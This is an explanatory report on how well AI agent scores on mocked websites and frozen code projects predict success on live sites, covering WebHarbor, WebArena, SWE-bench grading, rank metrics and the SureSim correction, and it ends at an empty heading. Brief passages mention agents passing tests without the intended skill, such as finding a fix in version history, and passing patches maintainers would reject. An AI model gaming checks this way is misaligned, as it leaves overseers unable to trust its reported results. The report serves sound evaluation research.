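# How well agent benchmark scores on mocked environments predict success on live websites and real tasks

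## Mocked environments, live environments and what it means to predict

An AI agent is a language model combined with a harness, the software that gives the model tools, instructions and a step limit. The model receives a goal, takes a step such as clicking a button or editing a file, reads the result and chooses the next step, until it judges the work finished or hits a limit. The harness can matter as much as the model. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of one set of programming tasks in an early harness and 28.3% in a better one.

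Researchers measure agents with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, each with a starting situation and a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the agent completes. The same agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so careful testers run each task several times and average the results. The average can still make an agent seem more reliable than it is. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts, which would succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

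Most agent scores come from mocked environments, which are stand-ins for the real setting, such as a shop that researchers run on their own server, a virtual computer, a language model playing a customer, or an old copy of a software project. Companies use these scores to guess how an agent will do on real websites and real work. The direct way to check that guess is a paired comparison, in which testers run the same agents on matching tasks in both settings and compare the scores.

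### From recorded pages to the live web

Tests of web agents differ in how much of the real website they keep, and tests on recorded pages keep the least. For *Mind2Web* (2023), annotators wrote down the correct sequence of actions for tasks on real websites. The collection has 2,350 tasks on 137 sites, with a stored snapshot of the page for each step, according to *Region4Web* (2026). The agent has to name the next action in the recorded sequence. The pages do not respond, so the agent cannot explore. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) objected that a single "golden" path ignores other ways to complete the task.

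Self-hosted sites respond to an agent's actions. For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) used open-source software to build a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system, filled them with data sampled from real sites, and wrote 812 tasks for them. An agent can order goods or delete a review there, and a script afterwards resets every site to its starting state. However, the shop is only the same kind of site as Amazon and eBay, not a copy of either.

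Replicas are mocked environments that copy one particular site or app. The earlier collection REAL has 11 of them, and *WebHarbor* (2026) has 153, which coding agents built and human reviewers corrected. Replicas don't reproduce all of a site as large as Amazon. *WebHarbor* reproduces the pages, data and actions that its tasks need, and adds surrounding content, such as products that almost fit the task, so that an agent can't take an obvious shortcut.

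Live evaluation, the furthest from a mocked environment, means testing an agent on the real, running website. WebVoyager (He et al.) has 643 tasks on 15 live sites, including Amazon, Booking and Google Flights, where the agent must handle floating ads, pop-up windows and constant updates. It still doesn't fully represent the web people use, because it leaves out sites that require a login or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop automated visitors). It can therefore include few state-changing tasks, which alter something on the site, such as placing an order, making a booking or submitting a job application.

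Researchers test agents on mocked sites partly because live sites change and can block agents. In the WebHarbor experiments, bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, another live benchmark, and changes to the websites had made 22% of the WebVoyager tasks outdated. Two agents tested a month apart on a live site may therefore have faced different tests. *WebAnything* (2026) adds that on live sites it is difficult to set up a known starting state and keep the agent safely isolated. On a replica, an agent can practise purchases repeatedly without placing real orders.

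Mocked environments remove some of the obstacles that a working agent will meet. For example, a CAPTCHA adds noise to an experiment comparing two models, but an agent that can't get past one on a live site has failed to make the customer's booking.

### Graders

A grader is whatever decides whether an agent passes or fails. Anthropic sorts graders into code, models and people. For agents, it helps to split code graders into two kinds, for a total of four, because running a program's tests is a different check from looking inside a database.

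A test suite runs the software that an agent has written or changed and compares its behaviour with the expected results. A final-state check examines the environment after the agent stops. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent says "Your flight has been booked", and the check is whether the database contains a reservation, regardless of what the agent said. WebArena has state checks for orders and edited pages. OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a whole desktop computer, uses scripts to inspect files, settings and databases.

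Many tasks have no single right end state, so testers often use a language-model judge, which is given the task, the agent's answer and some screenshots and decides whether the agent succeeded. He et al. found that a judge built on GPT-4V agreed with people 85.3% of the time, though *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) later reported 74% to 79% agreement for the same method with other models as judges. The last kind of grader is a person, and He et al. used human verdicts as their main measure because only 22.3% of their tasks had an answer stable and complete enough to write down in advance.

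Some benchmarks also combine several ways of checking answers. WebArena requires an exact match for some written answers, accepts any answer containing the key phrase for others, and uses GPT-4 to judge whether the rest mean the same as the reference answer.

Grading with code is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it can wrongly fail an agent that does something valid the grader's author did not expect. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. Language-model judges handle varied behavior better, but their verdicts can change from run to run and need calibration against human graders, who are slow and expensive.

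SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for coding agents, shows how a test suite works as a grader. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, began with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a code project, from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the project had merged, that resolved a reported issue, and that also changed the project's tests. Then they ran the new tests with and without the rest of the change, and threw out every case in which no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks. Grading an agent on one of them takes four steps:

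1. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It does not see the tests.
2. It edits the code, and the harness saves the edits as a patch.
3. The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the issue is gone. The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after, so they check whether the agent has broken anything else.
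4. The patch counts as a success only if every test in both groups passes.

In one SWE-bench task, a function called kernS in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". The hidden test calls kernS on that same input and checks that it returns the right expression. Each SWE-bench task has at least one such fail-to-pass test, and a median of 51 further tests check that existing behaviour still works. There is no partial credit, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one existing feature scores the same as no patch, as *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out. Any patch that passes the tests succeeds, even if it differs from the reference patch (some papers call it the golden patch), which is the human-written change that the project merged.

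### Two substitutions

A benchmark score can mislead because the mocked site is easier or harder than the real one, or because the automatic grader passes work that the person who requested it would reject, or fails work they would accept. People who distrust benchmarks often don't distinguish between these two problems.

A benchmark can mock the setting, replace human judgment with an automatic grader, or do both. WebVoyager runs agents on live websites but uses GPT-4V to grade them. If people watched recordings of agents in WebArena and decided which had done the job, the setting would be mocked but the judgment would be human. SWE-bench makes both substitutions, using a frozen copy of the project in place of the living one and tests in place of the maintainer who would have to accept the change. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues,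 2026) cites a finding that maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing patches they reviewed. A more faithful copy of the repository would not help identify those patches. That requires a holistic review, in which a person judges whether the whole result could be used as it is.

Kirgis and colleagues divide the problem differently, using a distinction from measurement theory. Internal validity concerns the step from score to ability. For example, an agent that finds the fix in the project's version history passes without the skill the test is supposed to measure. External validity concerns the step from ability to real-world use. For instance, an agent may fix the bug correctly but write code that nobody wants to maintain. A poor grader can undermine either step, so their distinction does not map neatly onto setting and grader. They concede that the line between the two kinds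 of validity can move. A tight spending limit makes a test a bad measure of what a model could do, but the test may still be a fair measure of the model under that limit.

Whether a benchmark predicts well enough depends on who is using it. A team choosing between two models needs the benchmark to rank them correctly, and can tolerate scores that are 30 points too high. A travel company deciding whether to let an agent book unsupervised needs the scores themselves to be accurate, because it will pay for every failure. A software team needs to know whether it can merge a change that passes the tests. If the same tests determine both the ranking and the scores, neither will show this.

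### Measures of prediction

Suppose that $N$ agents attempt matching tasks in a mocked and a real setting. Write $M_i$ for the mocked score of agent $i$ and $R_i$ for its real score. The level gap is the difference in percentage points,

$$G_i = M_i - R_i,$$

and its mean over the agents shows how far the mocked scores run too high or too low overall.

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of scores fit a straight line:

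$$r = \frac{\sum_i (M_i-\bar M)(R_i-\bar R)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (M_i-\bar M)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}}$$

Here $\bar M$ and $\bar R$ are the mean scores. $r$ ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line. It doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores, so adding 40 points to every mocked score would leave $r$ unchanged.

Rank agreement, the extent to which two tests put the same agents in the same order, calls for the Spearman correlation. This is Pearson's formula applied to ranks instead of scores. If no agents tie, it simplifies to

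$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between an agent's two ranks.

Spearman's measure treats all swaps of neighbours alike, and they are not alike. If two agents succeed on 30% and 28% of real tasks, a mocked test that reverses them has made an error within the noise. Reversing agents at 50% and 30% is a blunder. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, therefore proposed the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV. Let $V_{ij} = |R_i - R_j|$ if the mocked and real scores put agents $i$ and $j$ in different orders, and $V_{ij} = 0$ if they agree. Then

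$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j} V_{ij}.$$

For each agent, the metric takes the largest real difference among the pairs that the mocked environment puts in the wrong order. It averages these differences over all agents, and a perfect score is zero.

The scores in this table are invented. Four agents attempt the same tasks on a live site and on three different mocks of it.

| | Live site | Mock 1 | Mock 2 | Mock 3 |
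|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50% | 92% | 52% | 31% |
| Agent B | 30% | 84% | 27% | 49% |
| Agent C | 28% | 80% | 31% | 27% |
| Agent D | 12% | 64% | 10% | 13% |
| Mean level gap (points) | | +50 | 0 | 0 |
| Pearson $r$ | | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| Spearman $\rho$ | | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| MMRV | | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Mock 1 ranks the agents in the same order as the live site, so $\rho$ is 1 and MMRV is 0. For Pearson, the mocked scores differ from their mean of 80 by 12, 4, 0 and −16, and the live scores differ from their mean of 30 by 20, 0, −2 and −18. The products add up to 528, and dividing by $\sqrt{416 \times 728} \approx 550$ gives 0.96. All three figures are at or near their best possible values, but the level gaps are 42, 54, 52 and 52 points. Agent D, for example, completes 64% of the tasks on the mock and 12% on the live site.

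Mock 2 ranks B and C in the wrong order. Each is off by one rank, so $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.80$. Only 2 points separate them on the live site, so MMRV is $(0+2+2+0)/4 = 1$ point, or 0.01. Mock 3 swaps A and B instead, which also gives a $\rho$ of 0.80, but 20 points separate those two on the live site, so MMRV is $(20+20+0+0)/4 = 10$ points, or 0.10. Mock 3 also shows that a mean level gap can mislead, since its gap is zero even though one agent scores 19 points too low and another 19 points too high.

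Four agents can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a mock that carried no information about live performance would still produce a perfect $\rho$ one time in 24.

MMRV and the practice of reporting it beside a correlation for paired tests come from robotics, where physical trials are slow and researchers much prefer to test a policy (the program that controls the robot) in simulation. How well simulation predicts physical results varies widely. *WorldComposer* (Lu, Shen et al., 2026) found a Pearson correlation of 0.91 across four policies and three tasks, but with only 20 physical trials per configuration, a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 11 points either way. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong et al., 2026) reported a mean Pearson correlation of 0.911 and an MMRV of 0.018 over seven tasks. The Pearson correlation for an earlier simulator, run for comparison, was more than 0.59 lower,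 so a high correlation for one simulator does not show that simulation in general predicts well. *H2RBench* (Xiao, Zhan et al., 2026) reported a Pearson correlation of 0.89, a Spearman correlation of 0.85 and an MMRV of 0.06, but it used separately trained policies for the simulator and the robot, so it compares training methods rather than the same policy in both settings. *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment* (Liu, Shen et al., 2026), which presents the software PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5, found Spearman correlations of only 0.18 to 0.58 for nine models. Eight of the nine succeeded in fewer than 5% of physical trials, and models with such similar success rates are hard to rank. The correlation can also depend on what is measured. In *MANIGUARD* (2026), simulated and physical success rates correlated at 0.91, while the rates at which the robots broke safety rules correlated at 0.09.

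Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts results outside the test that produced it. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) argue that it should replace the average score as the basis for ranking agents. They define it using ranks alone, as the correlation between an agent's rank on the tasks used for the ranking and its rank on other tasks. Their main evidence is an industrial-maintenance competition with 149 teams, which had a public leaderboard and a hidden final evaluation. In the planning track, the two rankings correlated at 0.69 over 20 teams. In the execution track, the correlation was −0.13 over 13 teams, with an uncertainty range from −0.64 to 0.45. Because that range includes both a strong reversal and moderate agreement, they rightly treat the execution result as only suggestive.

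The planning track is more informative because it shows that a definition based on ranks can miss a drop in scores. The order held up fairly well there, but hidden scores averaged 11.3 points below public ones. Patel and colleagues propose three further checks, from mildest to most severe: holding back tasks at random, holding back whole families of equipment (for example, ranking the agents on chillers and then testing them on hydraulic pumps), and rewording the same request. They consider the random split so mild that passing it means little and failing it is damning. Even the most severe check keeps the agent in the benchmark's own environment and uses its grader, so it tests less than a move to a live website would.

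## WebHarbor: the same agents on replica and live websites

Running the same agents on a website and on a copy of it is a more direct test than any that Patel and colleagues propose, and *WebHarbor* comes closest to doing this. It compares four agents' scores on WebVoyager's live sites with their scores on replicas of the same 15 sites. All four agents scored higher on the replicas, by 4.4 to 18.8 points, and they ranked in the same order on both. But the paper also has evidence against mocked tests, because a model that improved by 17 points on live sites got worse on WebArena.

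### Building the replicas

To decide what each replica had to contain, the developers started with WebVoyager's tasks. They then added the sites in Online-Mind2Web, which brought the total from 15 sites to 153. Most Online-Mind2Web tasks only ask the agent to look something up, so for those sites the developers wrote new tasks involving accounts, bookings and purchases. A coding agent built each replica, following instructions with five stages:

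1. Explore the real site in a browser, record its pages, menus and forms, and build a working copy with its own database and images.
2. Write 15 to 20 tasks, reusing any WebVoyager tasks that apply.
3. Attempt every task on the copy. Wherever a page, a form or a product is missing, add it and try again.
4. Make the tasks harder to pass by accident. For each one, add at least five items that fail exactly one of the conditions, and keep the answer off the search results page.
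5. Freeze the starting database, so that a reset returns the site to exactly the same state.

Coding agents miss many of their own mistakes. In a pilot with 26 sites, 13 replicas had visual faults, such as pictures that didn't match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow functions, such as buttons that did nothing. Human reviewers therefore compared each replica with the original, carried out every task and sent back lists of faults. This usually took two or three rounds of one to two hours each. After five months, 57 contributors had produced 3,518 tasks, of which about 32% require a login and 36% change something on the site.

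*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) used a coding agent to clone 149 sites with less human help than WebHarbor. On average, each site took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60. Four graduate students who checked a sample rated the sites 4.7 out of 5 for appearance and could complete 90% of the tasks, but search worked only 81% of the time. The automatic grader was right in 76% of cases, so a replica that looks convincing can still produce wrong scores.

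*WebHarbor* approximates interactive maps and live price tickers or replaces them with static versions, and it can't reproduce personalised pages, outside services or the constant changes to a real site. The coding agent's instructions call for roughly 50 to 200 main items per site where the subject allows, and a search engine that ranks them by the words they share with the query. An agent shopping on such a site therefore has a much smaller catalogue and a simpler search than a real customer. The developers also repaired each replica until every task could be finished, which isn't guaranteed on a real website. Both differences should raise replica scores, while the deliberate near misses should lower them.

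### Four agents in both places

Two of the four agents use Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models, one with 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 4 billion. The third uses OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and the fourth is Orchard-4B, a small agent credited to *Orchard* (2026), an open-source framework for training agents.

| Agent | Live WebVoyager | Replicas of the same sites | Level gap (points) |
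|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 74.1% | 78.5% | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4% | 76.4% | +10.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9% | 74.7% | +18.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6% | 62.8% | +10.2 |

The mean level gap is almost 11 points. The order is the same in both columns, so Spearman's $\rho$ is 1 and the MMRV is 0. Pearson's correlation is 0.80, which is the sum of the products of the differences from the two means (167) divided by $\sqrt{291 \times 149} \approx 208$.

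The perfect match in rank order is weaker evidence than it looks. With only four agents, chance alone would produce it once in 24 times. The replicas also barely separate the top three agents, whose scores span 3.8 points there and 18.2 points on the live sites. Even with 600 tasks per agent, the difference between two scores near 76% would have a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a second run could easily change the order. GPT-5.1 looks almost as good as the larger Qwen model on the replicas but scored 10.5 points lower on the live sites.

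GPT-6 Astra passed 87% of a separate, harder set of 306 replica tasks when scripts checked the results, and 95% when a language model judged them. Scores that high leave little room to tell the best agents apart.

### Differences between the two sides

A paired comparison needs the same tasks on both sides, and here only the sites are known to match. The coding agent's instructions are to reuse the WebVoyager tasks that apply and then add others. The task counts also suggest the two sets differ. The developers used 2,288 tasks for training, which was 80% of the tasks on 123 sites, so those sites have about 2,860 of the 3,518 tasks. That leaves about 660 for the other 30 sites, only half of which are WebVoyager sites. Unless the other half have almost no tasks, the suite can't contain all 643 WebVoyager tasks.

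Some of the live scores probably come from earlier experiments. In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small web agent on live sites and published WebVoyager scores for several agents. Their scores for the two Qwen models, 66.4% and 52.6%, match those in the table. Their own agent, OpenWebRL-4B, scored 74.1%, the same as the table's live score for Orchard-4B. At least five people worked on both projects, so OpenWebRL-4B and Orchard-4B are probably the same agent.

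If they are, the perfect order is even less impressive. Anyone would expect OpenWebRL-4B to beat Qwen3-VL-4B, because it is the same model with further training, and would expect the 235-billion-parameter model to beat the 4-billion-parameter one from the same family. Only 8 of the 24 possible orders satisfy both expectations, so a random guess among those 8 would be right one time in eight.

Differences in grading alone could also create or hide an 11-point gap, if a lenient judge graded one side of a comparison and a strict script graded the other. Yang and colleagues used a GPT-4o judge for their WebVoyager scores. *WebHarbor* graded every agent on the 306 replica tasks with both scripts and a language-model judge. The judge's pass rate was higher in all 12 cases, by up to 12.7 points, although runs graded by only one of the two methods may account for a little of the difference.

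The harness also has to match. On those 306 tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 27% in a harness that works through screenshots and clicks, and 80% in a general-purpose coding harness with the same kind of browser tools. GPT-4.1 passed 26% in the first and 1% in the second.

### Blocked and outdated tasks

*WebHarbor* attributes the higher replica scores to the absence of access restrictions and changing content. The share of tasks that bot detection blocked, about 38%, comes from Online-Mind2Web, so it doesn't apply directly to the gaps in the table. The 22% of tasks that were outdated comes from WebVoyager itself, and a simple model shows how much it could explain. Suppose that a share $b$ of the live tasks is impossible, and that the agent does as well on the rest as it does on the replicas. Then

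$$R_i = (1-b)\,M_i, \qquad b = 1 - \frac{R_i}{M_i}.$$

No single share of impossible tasks, $b$, explains the whole gap for all four agents. It would have to be 13% for the large Qwen model, 16% for the small one, 25% for GPT-5.1 and 6% for Orchard-4B. A share of 22% is large enough to account for the gap for every agent except GPT-5.1, but it would give Orchard-4B a live score of 61%, well below its actual 74%.

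This explanation has a more serious problem. Yang and colleagues used a 595-task version of WebVoyager that earlier researchers had cleaned up by removing infeasible tasks and updating old dates. They also paid for a browser service that solves CAPTCHAs and keeps sessions stable. If the three matching scores are theirs, most of the blocked and outdated tasks were gone before the agents started, and those gaps of 4 to 10 points must come mainly from easier sites, different tasks or a different grader. GPT-5.1 isn't in their results, and if it ran without these aids, blocked and outdated tasks may explain more of its gap.

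Outdated and blocked tasks also affect prediction differently. Outdated tasks make a live score too low, because users don't ask agents to do things like book flights for past dates. A blocked task is a real failure for a customer whose agent has no CAPTCHA-solving service. When Yang and colleagues inspected 100 failures on Online-Mind2Web without such a service, 51 came from access restrictions, pages that didn't load and similar problems. Another 27 came from faulty reasoning or missing knowledge, 13 from misreading or misclicking the page, and 9 from unclear tasks or wrong verdicts. A replica leaves out the access and loading problems, the largest group, and a live benchmark with a CAPTCHA-solving service leaves out many of them too.

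### A model that improved on live sites and got worse on WebArena

The evidence against mocked tests comes from four versions of the same 4-billion-parameter model. The first is the original Qwen3-VL-4B. Yang and colleagues made the second by training the original to imitate 412 successful attempts by a larger model. They made the third, OpenWebRL-4B, by training the second on live websites with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. They made the fourth, WebHarbor-4B, by training the second with the same method on the replicas instead.

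The live score in this table is the average of the WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web scores. The WebArena scores come from a subset of 226 tasks, and the last column gives results on the 306 replica tasks, as scored by the scripts.

| Version | Live average | WebArena | Replica test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.3% | 17.3% | 19.7% |
| Imitation training | 53.6% | 26.1% | 29.1% |
| Then practice on live sites | 70.6% | 20.4% | 19.7% |
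| Or practice on replicas | 75.8% | 28.8% | 30.0% |

Practice on live sites raised the average score on the live tests by 17 points and lowered the WebArena score by 5.7 points. A developer who used WebArena to choose between the two versions would have kept the one that was worse at the kind of work in the live tests.

The two tests disagree about only one pair of models, and that pair is 17 points apart on live sites. The rank violation is therefore

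$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{0 + 17.0 + 17.0 + 0}{4} = 8.5 \text{ points},$$

or 0.085. Spearman's $\rho$ is 0.80, which sounds respectable, and Pearson's $r$ is about 0.60.

The drop on WebArena is about 13 tasks out of 226. If the two runs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 points, so this drop alone could be chance. But the score fell further on the replica test set, by 9.4 points with a standard error of about 3.5, and it also fell in a version of WebArena where the agents had to log in themselves. Chance probably doesn't explain all three drops. Even if it did, a test that tracked live performance should have shown a large gain, and none of the three showed any.

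The most likely explanation is that the tests contain different tasks. *WebHarbor* sorted the Online-Mind2Web tasks by type. Of the 139 tasks with valid results for all three agents it compared, 128 were information retrieval. WebArena and the replica test set include many more tasks that change something, such as posting a comment or editing a record. Practice on live sites may have made the model better at finding information and worse at other tasks.

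The paired comparison supports this, if Orchard-4B and OpenWebRL-4B are the same agent. On the replicas of the WebVoyager sites, that agent beat the original model by 15.7 points. On the 306-task set, the two tied at 19.7%. Both sets of tasks run on replicas from the same developers, so artificial websites can't be the whole reason for the tie.

The fourth model's results also suggest that the choice of tasks matters. Its training differed from OpenWebRL-4B's mainly in the sites and tasks, and it improved on both live sites and WebArena. Its biggest lead over OpenWebRL-4B on WebArena, 21.4 points, was on transactions. But it led on every other type of task too, so a shortage of practice with transactions can't be the full explanation. (Its 5-point lead on live sites is less certain, because *WebHarbor* left blocked runs out of its live scores, while Yang and colleagues relied on the CAPTCHA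 service.) Comparing the imitation-trained model with OpenWebRL-4B on WebArena's information tasks alone would be a cleaner check. If practice on live sites helped there, the choice of tasks would explain the reversal. If it hurt there too, the problem would lie in WebArena's websites or its graders.

If the choice of tasks explains the mismatch, WebArena mispredicts performance on the live tests because they consist mostly of lookups. It might be a better guide than those tests for an agent that will edit records or place orders, but neither live benchmark has enough such tasks to check this.

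### Correcting mock scores with a few live runs

A developer who can do thousands of mock runs but only a few dozen live ones can use both together. Robotics researchers have the same problem with simulated and physical trials. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of coding agents that write programs for robots, reports that current papers rarely state the link between simulation and reality. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents SureSim, a method that measures this link by running the same robot on a small number of matching real and simulated trials, then uses the differences to correct a large number of further simulated trials.

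The method carries over to websites. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if the agent completes task $i$ on the live site and 0 if it fails, and let $F_i$ be the same for the mocked site. The agent attempts $n$ tasks in both places and $N$ further tasks only on the mock. The estimate of its live success rate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - F_i) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=n+1}^{n+N}F_j.$$

The second term is the mock score. The first, which Badithela and colleagues call the rectifier, corrects it by the average difference between live and mock results on the paired tasks. If the agent passes 70% of the mock runs and does 10 points worse live on the paired tasks, the estimate is 60%. The main version of SureSim also includes the paired tasks in the second average, which makes little difference when $N$ is large. The estimate is right on average however biased the mock is, provided that all the tasks are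 drawn at random from the same pool.

How precise it is depends on how well the mock predicts individual tasks. If the tasks are independent, the variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma_Y^2 + \sigma_F^2 - 2\rho_t\,\sigma_Y\sigma_F}{n} + \frac{\sigma_F^2}{N},$$

where $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_F^2$ are the variances of a single live and a single mock result, and $\rho_t$ is the correlation between them across tasks. This isn't the correlation of 0.80 in the four-agent comparison, which is across agents. A mock can rank agents perfectly and still be poor at predicting which tasks any one of them will fail.

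Take an agent that succeeds on 60% of tasks live and 70% on the mock, and suppose that mock runs are unlimited, so the last term disappears. Then $\sigma_Y^2 = 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$ and $\sigma_F^2 = 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. With a task-level correlation of 0.8, the variance per pair is

$$0.24 + 0.21 - 2 \times 0.8 \times \sqrt{0.24 \times 0.21} \approx 0.09.$$

That is about as high as the correlation can go with these success rates. At that correlation, out of 100 tasks, the agent passes 60 in both places, passes 10 only on the mock, and fails 30 in both. With a correlation of 0.2, it passes about 46 in both places, 14 only on the live site and 24 only on the mock, and the variance rises to 0.36. Live runs alone have a variance of 0.24, so the correction makes the estimate worse. With these success rates, the mock helps only if the correlation exceeds 0.47.

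SureSim always gives the simulated results full weight, which is why a poor mock can do damage. *PPI++* (2023), which improves the general statistical method behind SureSim, adds a weight $\lambda$ that can shrink the influence of the predictions. For a success rate, *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) writes the estimate in a form equivalent to

$$\hat\mu_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - \lambda F_i) + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j=n+1}^{n+N}F_j.$$

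Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the SureSim estimate, and setting $\lambda = 0$ leaves out the mock runs. With unlimited mock runs, the best $\lambda$ is $\rho_t\sigma_Y/\sigma_F$, which reduces the variance per pair to $\sigma_Y^2(1-\rho_t^2)$. In the example, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.86 for the good mock and 0.21 for the poor one.

The table shows the variance per live run and, in brackets, roughly how many live runs the developer needs for a standard error of 5 points.

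| Method | Task-level correlation 0.8 | Task-level correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Live runs alone | 0.24 (96 runs) | 0.24 (96 runs) |
| Mock at full weight | 0.09 (36 runs) | 0.36 (144 runs) |
| Mock at the best weight | 0.09 (35 runs) | 0.23 (92 runs) |

With the best weight, using the poor mock does no harm, but it saves only about four live runs in a hundred. In practice the developer also has to estimate the weight, often from a few dozen pairs. Badithela and colleagues tested a related weighted method and found that its confidence intervals could miss the true value more often than they should. The intervals from their own method, SureSim, keep their guarantee even with few trials. SureSim also has a hedged version, which combines the corrected interval with one from real trials alone.

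SureSim's savings on real robots were modest. With 60 paired trials and a correlation of 0.72, it needed just over 25% fewer physical trials for the same precision. With a different robot policy and a correlation of 0.59, it needed just over 20% fewer. In a third experiment, the correlation was about −0.05 and simulation didn't help.

The third experiment used the same policy as the second but left out one of the object's four starting positions. That position was hard in both simulation and reality, and it accounted for much of the correlation. For the three easier positions, simulation results didn't predict which trials would fail. Similarly, a mocked website's scores could correlate well with live results because of a few obviously hard tasks, and that correlation could disappear when a developer tests only routine ones.

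Using this method on websites would require the same tasks on the live site and the replica, which the four-agent comparison probably lacks. Blocked live runs would also have to count as failures if agents will be blocked in real use, because dropping them would make the corrected scores reflect an easier web than the real one. Each agent also needs its own correction. Taking 10 points off every replica score would be almost exactly right for both Qwen models, but it would put GPT-5.1 about 9 points too high and Orchard-4B about 6 points too low.

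## Online-Mind2Web: high reported scores re-measured on live websites

Live runs are a useful check on a mock score only if the live scores can be trusted. In early 2025, developers were reporting success rates of almost 90% on WebVoyager, which runs on real websites, but Xue, Qi and colleagues suspected that web agents were much less capable. For *An Illusion of Progress?*, they built another live benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, and had people check every attempt by six agents. The best agent completed 61% of the tasks, and four of the six completed about 30%.

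### Six agents on 136 websites

Most of the tasks come from Mind2Web, the older collection of recorded pages. When Xue and colleagues checked 650 of its tasks, 47% no longer worked or had an outdated reference path. They discarded those, along with vague tasks and sites that use CAPTCHAs, and added 75 new tasks on popular sites. The final set has 300 tasks on 136 sites. A task is easy if a person needs at most 5 steps, medium if they need 6 to 10, and hard if they need 11 or more.

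Each agent started on the website named in the task, with instructions not to use Google. At least two people judged every attempt from the agent's actions and screenshots, and a third settled disagreements.

The table shows these results next to the WebVoyager scores that developers had published for three of the agents, as collected in *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026). Most of the scores by difficulty come from Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* page, which tracks results on the benchmark. Operator's medium and hard scores are calculated from its total and the published averages.

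| Agent | WebVoyager, as reported | Online-Mind2Web | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (OpenAI) | 87% | 61.3% | 83.1% | 58.0% | 43.2% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | | 56.3% | 90.4% | 49.0% | 32.4% |
| SeeAct | | 30.7% | 60.2% | 25.2% | 8.1% |
| Browser Use | 89% | 30.0% | 55.4% | 26.6% | 8.1% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | | 29.0% | 56.6% | 20.3% | 14.9% |
| Agent-E | 73.2% | 28.0% | 49.4% | 26.6% | 6.8% |

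Browser Use scored 59 points lower on Online-Mind2Web than its developers had reported on WebVoyager, while Agent-E scored 45 points lower and Operator 26. Browser Use went from 2 points ahead of Operator to 31 points behind. SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, did as well as three of the newer agents. Even Operator often got details wrong, and 58% of its failures came from filters and sorting, such as setting the wrong price range.

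The test conditions may partly explain some of the low scores. SeeAct, Browser Use and Agent-E had only 25 steps per task, and Claude 3.7 had 50, with its extended reasoning switched off. Yang and colleagues list results for a later model, Gemini 3 Flash, whose score on Online-Mind2Web rose from 34.8% to 44.8% when its step limit was raised from 30 to 100 in the same harness. A gain of that size would close only part of Browser Use's 59-point gap.

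These scores are now out of date. The OSU NLP Group, which maintains the benchmark, keeps separate leaderboards for human-judged and automatically judged results. Hark's agent Handoff leads the human-judged results with 97.7%, according to Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents*. Yutori's Navigator n1.5 has 97.3%. Among automatically judged results, Steel.dev's April 2026 list has Browser Use's cloud agent at 97.0%, as scored by Browser Use's own judge, and GPT-5.4 at 93%.

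Online-Mind2Web could once be used to identify weak agents, but it can no longer separate the strongest ones. Handoff leads Navigator n1.5 by one task out of 300, and human grading isn't exact enough for that to mean much. Yutori's *Introducing Navigator n1.5* (2026) reports that the company's own evaluation gave Navigator 94.5%, and that the official reviewers, whom developers pay to check their attempts, raised it to 97.3%.

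### Why a live benchmark gave such high scores

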